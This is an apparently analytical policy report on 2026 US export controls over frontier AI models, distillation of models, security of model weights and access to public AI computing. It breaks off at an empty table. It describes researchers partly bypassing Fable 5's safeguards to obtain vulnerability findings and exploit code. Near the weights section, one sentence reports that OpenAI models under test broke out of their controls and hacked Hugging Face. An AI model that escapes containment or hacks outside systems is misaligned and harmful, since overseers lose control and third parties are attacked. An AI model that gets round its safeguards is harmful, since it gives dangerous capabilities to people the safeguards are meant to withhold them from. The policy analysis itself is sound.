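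Controls on a private American model are useful only to the extent that it is more capable than the best published model. If a free model has the same dangerous capability, a ban on the American model mostly hurts its customers.

### The June 2026 directive

The second attempt began soon after the White House chose a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order set up a way for developers to work with the government voluntarily before releasing frontier models.

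Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a reliable way around Fable 5's safeguards would give ordinary customers the same abilities.

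Researchers at Amazon found a partial way around them. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's staff in California if they were foreigners without permanent residency.

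Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted the same day, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

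The two sides then negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and that Lutnick judged the safeguards adequate. The list covered major U.S. firms and government agencies, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the worry was who would use it.

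Lutnick withdrew the remaining requirements on 30 June. His letter, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for exports, reexports, transfers and their "deemed" versions. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

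By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also committed to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

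### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses these to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, usually because of who might receive them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has sent them fairly regularly about chip exports to China, and that they often come before a public rule. The April 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20 was typical in that it involved a physical product and a known destination, whereas the letter to Anthropic involved an online service and nearly everyone outside the United States.

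#### Is a query an export?

Commerce's argument was strongest for the model weights. An engineer who can open the weights file has received the model itself, and copying the file to a server in Frankfurt sends it out of the country. Mayer Brown still sees a problem, because the EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick's letter didn't identify one. The definition does list "models" as a form technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

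Export controls are much harder to apply to queries. A Fable 5 customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing treated that kind of access as a service rather than an export. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS also wrote in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not amount to releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

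Commerce's best reply is that, through distillation, access to a model can eventually reveal much of what the weights contain. That may justify giving BIS the power to control queries, but it is a poor reason to think BIS already has it. A doctor in Toronto who asks a model about a drug interaction hasn't copied any of it. A rule against large-scale copying would limit how many queries users can send, rather than restrict them by nationality. And if BIS could already license remote use, Congress would hardly need to consider the Remote Access Security Act to give it that power.

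#### The emerging-technology provision

Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows Commerce to impose these controls by telling a person that a licence is required, so Commerce can use a letter.

The power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked on 18 June whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority to bypass it. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the letter arrived, which left no time for public comment on that model. Commerce would have needed to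 show that an earlier process had identified the technology in terms broad enough to include it.

#### The military-intelligence provision

The letter's other basis was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for any item under the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited this risk in the letter.

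The danger is plausible. Military hackers would want a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes attacks, and they could easily open an account under a false name in a third country. The ease of doing so is the best argument for a worldwide requirement, since a ban on users in China would only lead Chinese intelligence officers to hide their location.

But an officer who can pose as a Canadian can also pose as an American, and the requirement didn't bar Americans from using the models. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreigners. The requirement also covered people with no connection to the listed countries, such as a British engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco. Mayer Brown accepts that the military-intelligence concern has a factual basis in the public record, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner.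 A court might defer to the government about the risk and still find that the requirement went much further than the provision allows.

#### Sanctions powers

The President could have considered the International Emergency Economic Powers Act instead. The Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so whether access counts as an "export" matters less. But the act protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the existing emergency order on communications technology mainly covers foreign products entering the United States. According to Harvard Law Review, this route is even shakier than the EAR.

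### Did the evidence justify the shutdown?

Commerce had reason to act quickly. A foreign intelligence service could use a few hours of access to find flaws in power grids or banks, and closing its account afterwards would not erase what it had learned. The government also had a report from researchers at a large American technology company that included working exploit code. An official who mistakenly waited for certainty would have found that decision much harder to defend to Congress than acting too early.

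Anthropic's tests make the Amazon finding look far less alarming. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers with the Amazon report could easily check it. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese hacker could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

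The evidence did show that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect, as Anthropic had admitted at launch. Its researchers distinguish narrow bypasses, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock many. Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic warned that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models. The warning is self-serving, but no developer has shown that it can block every bypass.

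A new classifier dealt with the reported technique within three weeks. Commerce could have asked for that fix first and ordered a suspension only if Anthropic refused or failed. The House members wanted to know whether anyone had tried this. The shutdown also harmed security, because the organisations that lost Mythos 5 were using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Axios reports that allies' cyber capabilities suffered as well.

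Secrecy made all of this harder to judge. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of the bypass. The public learned the letter's legal basis only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. Other developers could not tell whether their models crossed the same line, and some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out. Just Security notes that the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. There may be good reasons to keep a technique for bypassing safeguards secret, but they don't apply to the legal test or the conditions for restoring a model.

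### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a U.S. legal-technology company, sued the U.S. government on 23 June in federal court in Washington (case 1:26-cv-02225). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and other laws. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

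Legion's focus on the limits of the statute reflects how hard it is to challenge export controls. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on how agencies make and defend decisions, so a company usually has to show that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it weighed the evidence badly.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, which left little for a court to vacate. Courts often dismiss such a case as moot unless the government is likely to repeat what it did. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Legion could cite this as evidence that the government might impose the requirement again.

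The timing also shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits as a check on these letters, since a lawsuit takes months and a letter takes effect within hours. The company with the most at stake may also prefer to negotiate. In this case, a customer sued while Anthropic worked with the department that had shut down its product.

### Options for the next model

A drafter who wants to restrict a dangerous model has several tools. Some of them can work together.

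| Tool | How soon it can apply | Who can see the terms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | Within hours | Usually only the company and the government | Competitors can keep selling the same capability |
| Temporary 0Y521 classification | Once the departments agree and BIS publishes it | Everyone | It normally expires after a year |
| Capability threshold | After officials agree on tests | Everyone | Tests can miss abilities or become outdated |
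| Ban on users from listed countries | Once providers can screen users | Everyone | Users can hide where they are or who they work for |
| Staged release | Before the public launch | The government, the developer and chosen partners | Officials can favour some companies over others |

A letter is useful when a model has just shown a dangerous ability that no other available model has. BIS should name that ability in the letter and explain what would end the restriction. The letter should expire after a few weeks unless BIS renews it. These requirements would not have delayed Commerce much on 12 June.

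BIS could follow the letter with a classification in the 0Y521 series, which it uses for sensitive items that don't yet have a permanent entry on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests this for AI models. In January 2020, BIS used the series for certain software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. A classification normally lasts a year, and BIS can extend it. The technical description would be the same for every developer, so BIS couldn't restrict one company's model and ignore a competitor's equivalent. But putting a model on the list wouldn't make querying it an export, so a classification would control weights much better than online access.

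The technical description could rest on what a model can do instead of how many operations went into training it. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A threshold based on these criteria would have pointed to a quick repair rather than a worldwide shutdown. The government would need to run the tests itself, because a developer has an incentive to grade its own model leniently.

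Limiting a ban to users tied to China, Russia and similar countries would fit section 744.22 far better than the June letter did. It would probably change little for Anthropic, whose terms already exclude users in China and, since September 2025, companies majority-owned from China. It would matter more for a developer that sells to anyone. A legal ban would add penalties to restrictions a provider may already have promised, but it wouldn't help the provider detect users who give a false identity.

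Staged release avoids some of that problem, because the developer starts with a short list of organisations it knows and adds others later. Commerce adopted this approach for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. Banks and power companies can use early access to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools, and the developer can fix the bypasses that early users find.

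It also gives officials a lot of influence over who gets an advantage. A company on the list can use the best model for weeks while its competitor waits, and a hospital in an allied country may have nobody in Washington to argue for it. The government should publish the criteria for getting on the list and a deadline for general release. Without these, a voluntary arrangement can become an unwritten licence requirement, and a developer that has seen what happened to Fable 5 may not feel free to refuse.

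None of these tools fully replaces a standing control on weights. The Trump administration claimed power over queries, where its legal case is weakest, and five months later deleted the classification for weights, which it has a much stronger legal case for controlling. BIS could restore that classification without bringing back the Diffusion Rule's worldwide chip limits. It could keep the exclusions for published models and for the developer's own foreign employees, and require licences only for sending the unpublished weights of the most capable models to companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5. This would affect few legitimate businesses, and a Chinese developer that trained a frontier model in Texas would need a licence to send its unpublished weights home.

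## Preventing the copying and theft of models

A developer that can't obtain an American model's weights can still train its own model on the American model's answers, which is called distillation. Export law hardly restricts this, because the copier receives only text that the provider sells to its customers. Two bills in Congress would punish foreign companies that distill American models without permission. Stealing the weights is already a crime, but no general federal rule sets a standard for how well developers must guard them.

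### Why distillation needs so few chips

The copier starts with a model of its own, the "student". It sends questions to a stronger "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains the student to reproduce them. The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and train the student to score higher.

The copier saves the cost of the teacher's main training run and of all the experiments that failed along the way. A case from 2026 gives an idea of the scale. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges in one campaign against its Claude models. Suppose each answer was 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and the student used 100 billion weights to process each token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token:

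6 × 100 billion × 28.8 billion = about 1.7 × 10²² operations

A foreign data centre can offer a Chinese company 757 H100s without a licence under section 744.24. Those chips could finish this training in about 16 hours, or within a week if the answers were ten times longer. The same chips would need ten and a half years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The answers would cost about $720,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens.

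A developer that distills an American model still needs a capable "student" model to train on its outputs, and building that student from scratch takes far more computing than the distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, and is therefore a reason to keep the chip controls. This is partly right, because the controls still limit the student's size and how much its developer can experiment. But they can't preserve all of the American lead when rivals can gain part of it by paying to query American models.

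### What a copy inherits

Distillation transfers reasoning methods from one model to another very efficiently. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of improving the reasoning of a model with 32 billion weights. Training it by trial and error brought its score on a mathematics competition to 47 percent. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's own, much larger R1 model brought it to 72.6 percent, not far below R1's 79.8 percent.

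Some copying takes very little computing. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Afterward, the model solved 15 of 30 competition problems, up from 8. It improved less on graduate-level science questions, from 49 to 57 percent. A thousand worked solutions can teach a model to reason longer and check its work, but they contain few new facts, so the model still relies mostly on knowledge from its earlier training.

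A model distilled from another doesn't necessarily inherit its safeguards. The copier chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. Anthropic warns that a distilled model may therefore help with weapons or cyberattacks when the original would refuse. Less visible traits can transfer in some cases. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a student model could pick up a teacher model's preferences from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, when both started from the same base model. The effect disappeared when the base models differed, as they would for a Chinese developer copying Claude into its own model.

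Copying a model also works less well when its reasoning is hidden. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says Google probably started hiding Gemini's reasoning from users because it feared distillation.

### What developers have reported

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

| Accused company | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
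| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across the first three companies |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The first three campaigns focused on coding, reasoning and software tool use. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught the MiniMax campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer use.

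The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026. Anthropic described it in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks.

These figures are good evidence that the companies tried to extract Claude's abilities, but weaker evidence of how much the attempts helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the examples it used in its own 2025 experiment, so they can't explain much of its success. MiniMax's 13 million could have made a significant difference. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't inspect its logs.

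OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek in a letter to Congress in February. AP's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026) quotes Chinese officials' replies to the U.S. government's version of these charges. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the charges groundless and a smear on China's AI industry, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. The companies have said much less. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter.

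### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which its director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with developers and coordinating their defences. AP reports that the administration also promised to find ways to punish offenders.

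Three months later, Kratsios named a Chinese company, Moonshot. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accused it of using Claude Fable 5 to develop its new Kimi K3 model and of training on Nvidia GB300 servers, some possibly in Thailand. He gave no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable, and the company did not answer Johnson's questions.

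The dates make a limited version of the accusation more plausible than a sweeping one. When Kratsios wrote on 22 July, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 24 days because of the June shutdown. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but it could hardly have built a model with 2.8 trillion weights from them. Moonshot said on its website that K3 still trailed Fable 5.

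The administration has not followed the accusations with export restrictions. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the administration had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

### What H.R. 8283 would punish

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), numbered H.R. 8283, on 15 April. It protects "closed-source" models, meaning those whose American owners keep the weights private and offer access on their own terms. The offence is a "model extraction attack": extracting such a model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

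- It gets around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, such as their volume, their focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Training that follows the owner's terms is never an attack.

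The bill sets no minimum number of queries and covers more countries than its title suggests. An "entity of concern" can be a company from China or Russia, or any foreign person who carries out an attack. If a graduate student in Toronto repeated the *s1* experiment with an American model whose terms forbade it, her 1,000 questions would meet the bill's definition of an attack.

The bill also covers foreign companies that knowingly supply accounts to users whom the model's owner excludes because of the country they are in. A service is not covered solely because it helps people in those countries reach the internet for free expression.

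The State Department, working with the other departments that review export licences, would have 180 days to identify who had carried out attacks. It would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The Commerce Department would keep looking for new attacks and set up a confidential channel for developers to report them.

Two penalties could follow. The committee that runs the Entity List would have to vote on adding the offenders and any companies they own at least half of. The President could also freeze offenders' property in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them. The committee's vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment is complete, so none of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 would trigger it. The vote would also be due within 210 days of enactment, so if the assessment took its full 180 days, officials would have only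 a month of new attacks to consider.

### The Senate bill

Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5252, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), on 5 August. It defines an attack in almost the same words as Huizenga's bill but makes the penalties mandatory. Huizenga had already offered a revised version of his bill in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), puts Commerce in charge instead of State. *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, also describes the House bill as putting Commerce in charge.

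| | H.R. 8283 as introduced | Huizenga's June text | S. 5252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first assessment | State | Commerce | Commerce, through the head of BIS |
| Entity List | Committee must vote on later offenders | Same | BIS must add every offender it identifies |
| Freezing property | President may | President may | President must |
| Waiver | None, since sanctions are optional | Same | President may waive either penalty after certifying the national interest to Congress |

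The Senate bill also defines "United States person", a term the House bill leaves undefined, to include anyone located in the United States. The Senate bill would therefore cover a Chinese citizen who distilled Claude from abroad, but not one who did so from an office in California.

The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) describes the bill as authorising these penalties. The bill's text goes further, stating that BIS and the President "shall" impose them unless the President grants a waiver.

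Both bills let Commerce or State add countries from Country Group D:5 "as published on January 1, 2026". Cambodia was in the group on that date but left a month later, so officials could designate it under either bill even though the chip controls no longer treat it as embargoed. The drafters probably didn't intend this.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The U.S. Senate referred S. 5252 to the Banking Committee the day it was introduced. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the government's standards institute write guidance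 for defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Should distillation lead to sanctions?

Existing law offers little protection against copying from abroad. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, explains that prosecutors can rarely reach people abroad under the U.S. computer-fraud law, and that trade-secret law would require proof that particular outputs produced a competitor's abilities. Trade-secret law also fits poorly because a company that sells answers to customers is not keeping those answers secret. A developer can close the fraudulent accounts and sue for breach of contract, but a lawsuit won't deter a company with no assets in the United States.

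Supporters of the bills want to give such a company something to lose. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for the House bill, also says the bill would close a loophole in the chip controls. The threat would matter to Alibaba. BIS approved 75,000 advanced chips for it between December 2025 and May 2026, and Anthropic says the campaign against Claude began during that period. It makes little sense to license that many chips to a company without at least asking it about the accusation.

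Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would change less, because a company headquartered in Beijing already needs a licence for advanced chips. It might not stop Moonshot from querying American models either, since a query may not be an export. Freezing its property would have more effect, because Americans could no longer sell it services. But some Americans rely on Moonshot. AP notes that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, built a product on one of Moonshot's open models.

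The strongest objection concerns the third condition, breach of terms. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Whether it counts as an attack can depend entirely on a contract that the model's owner wrote and can change at any time. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that federal sanctions should not depend on breaking a company's terms of service, and wants explicit protection for open-source development and security research. Johnson raises the awkward point that critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse American developers of training their own models on other people's work without consent.

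Unauthorised distillation is also hard to prove. A provider's logs record what a customer asked but not what the customer did with the answers. AI-written text is common on the internet, so a Chinese model that sounds like Claude may have learned from public web pages. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told AP that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Officials would depend heavily on evidence from the accused company's American competitors. The Center for Data Innovation would require a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, which seems a reasonable minimum.

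The bills may also do less than their supporters hope. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) expects the House bill to require only five more staff and to lead to penalties for very few additional people and entities. BIS can already add a company to the Entity List, and AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) argues that the administration has several tools it could use now. The administration may prefer not to use them while it is extending a trade truce with China every few months. The Senate bill's main practical advantage is probably that the President would have to tell Congress why a company was not being punished.

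A better bill would punish fraud and circumventing access controls, and drop the condition on terms of service. All four campaigns that Anthropic reported involved fraudulent accounts, so the narrower offence would still cover them. It would miss a foreign customer who signed up honestly, distilled a model in breach of its terms and sold the results to a Chinese developer. But the model's owner can sue that customer, and that gap doesn't justify exposing every university experiment to sanctions.

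Developers can make copying harder. Anthropic stopped customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation in certain ways, which Zhou says limits the extraction of its models' reasoning. The change also burdens honest customers. Anthropic warns that software that shortens or rewrites a conversation partway through may need changes.

### Guarding the weights

An adversary who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including everything that distillation transfers badly. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, proposed five security levels for developers, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

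| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable intelligence services when the theft is a top priority |

Anthropic adopted stronger security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but said it was not aiming to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as major state programmes. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This is useful because the files are so large. A model as large as Kimi K3, stored at one byte per weight, takes up 2.8 terabytes. A thief could copy that in under three days over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, but would need about 260 days at one megabit per second, which gives the security team far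 longer to notice.

Outside hackers can't get past such a limit simply by stealing a password, but an employee who administers the system might be able to bypass it. Developers therefore also need to restrict how many people can access the weights and require two of them to approve a copy. The developers' own models have become another risk. Hansen recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke through their controls and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

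The best-known prosecution is that of an insider, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied thousands of pages of confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while working with technology companies in China, one of which he founded. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres, not model weights. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets, which carries up to 10 years per count, and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government and carries up to 15 years per count.

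The verdict shows that prosecutors can win such a case when the thief is in the United States. But it came more than three years after the copying began, and a conviction can't retrieve the files. Trade-secret law protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. This gives developers some reason to guard their weights, but the law doesn't specify which of RAND's levels is reasonable.

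No general federal rule requires developers to protect their models from theft. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions for storing model weights abroad. Developers that handle classified work or sell to the government have security duties under those arrangements, but these duties don't cover every commercial model. In 2025, California required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

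An amendment to the annual defence bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted in June, would create a programme to develop defences for AI data centres against foreign governments. The programme would include devices that can run a model but prevent anyone from extracting its weights. That could eventually make level 5 affordable, but developers could still choose level 2. Congress could require level 4 for the few models whose theft would do the most damage, and help pay for it, since few companies can defend against a foreign intelligence service alone.

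## Deciding who may use publicly funded AI computing

The U.S. government also offers researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and some small companies free time on AI chips, along with data and models. Access depends on eligibility rules rather than export licences.

These rules mainly withhold a subsidy, because a Chinese company that can't use government chips for free can still rent chips in Texas. Eligibility matters more for things that nobody can rent, such as sensitive federal data or an account inside a national laboratory's network.

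### What the government offers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers with computing, data and models that federal agencies and companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the private partners and reports that the pilot, which was due to expire in January 2026, is becoming permanent.

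Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states as users over two and a half years. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won $35 million over five years to run, with a centre at the University of Texas, an operations centre for the NAIRR. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), says the new centre will set security requirements for users. The new centre won't own the main computers or choose which ones join the programme.

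The Energy Department runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers at its national laboratories. Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, has more than 60,000 AI-capable processors. The department contributes some computing to the NAIRR and awards much more through its own competitions. The largest of these, INCITE, has long accepted proposals from researchers outside the United States, so the department relies more on vetting people and projects than on restricting access by location.

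The newest resource is the "American Science and Security Platform". The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Executive Order 14363 of November 2025, directed the Energy Secretary to build it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the platform will combine the laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, scientific AI models and AI agents that can automate research.

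### Two texts for a permanent NAIRR

Congress has two proposals for putting the NAIRR into law, with nearly the same rule about who can use it but very different rules about foreign ties. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), dated 22 June, replaced the whole text of the CREATE AI Act. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a long discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte dated 2 June, contains the other proposal.

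| | CREATE AI Act substitute | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| When NSF must set up the NAIRR | If its director finds that the pilot succeeded | Within a year of enactment |
| Researchers, educators and students | Must be based in the United States and affiliated with a qualifying organisation | Same |
| Companies that qualify | Small businesses that have received federal funding | Companies under seven years old with fewer than 500 employees, and start-ups that certain officials designate |
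| Foreign tie that disqualifies | The organisation operates in a listed country | The individual works for a listed country, or has its authority to act for it |
| Duty to check users | None stated | NSF must ensure that each user qualifies |
| Operating staff | Only U.S. citizens, nationals and permanent residents | No citizenship rule |
| Security | Existing research-security laws | The same laws, plus minimum security requirements, reviews of applications, audits and optional stricter tiers |

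Under both texts, universities, non-profit institutions, federal agencies and federally funded research centres also qualify. NSF and the White House science office can add other categories. The substitute uses the "foreign country of concern" list and the draft uses the "covered nation" list, but both lists currently contain the same four countries, including China.

Both texts, which are only three weeks apart, come from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee adopted his CREATE AI Act substitute by voice vote, added an amendment on making the NAIRR's resources work together, and approved the bill 29 to 0. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) dates the vote to 25 June and shows no further step over the summer. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved in committee that summer had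 reached the House floor. The CREATE AI Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

The Great American draft has made less progress. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it on 4 June to get comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Washington Examiner) reports that they later introduced one part of it. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) identifies that part as the FRONTIER Act, which deals with the oversight of AI developers. The draft's NAIRR rules therefore remain a proposal, but they are useful to anyone amending the CREATE AI Act.

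### Testing the wording

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* describes the pilot as open to U.S.-based researchers and educators from U.S.-based institutions, including start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. The table compares this existing eligibility rule with the two proposals, assuming that each user is in the United States and that, unless stated otherwise, the applicants' organisations have no operations in China.

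| Applicant | Pilot | CREATE AI Act substitute | Great American draft |
|---|---|---|---|
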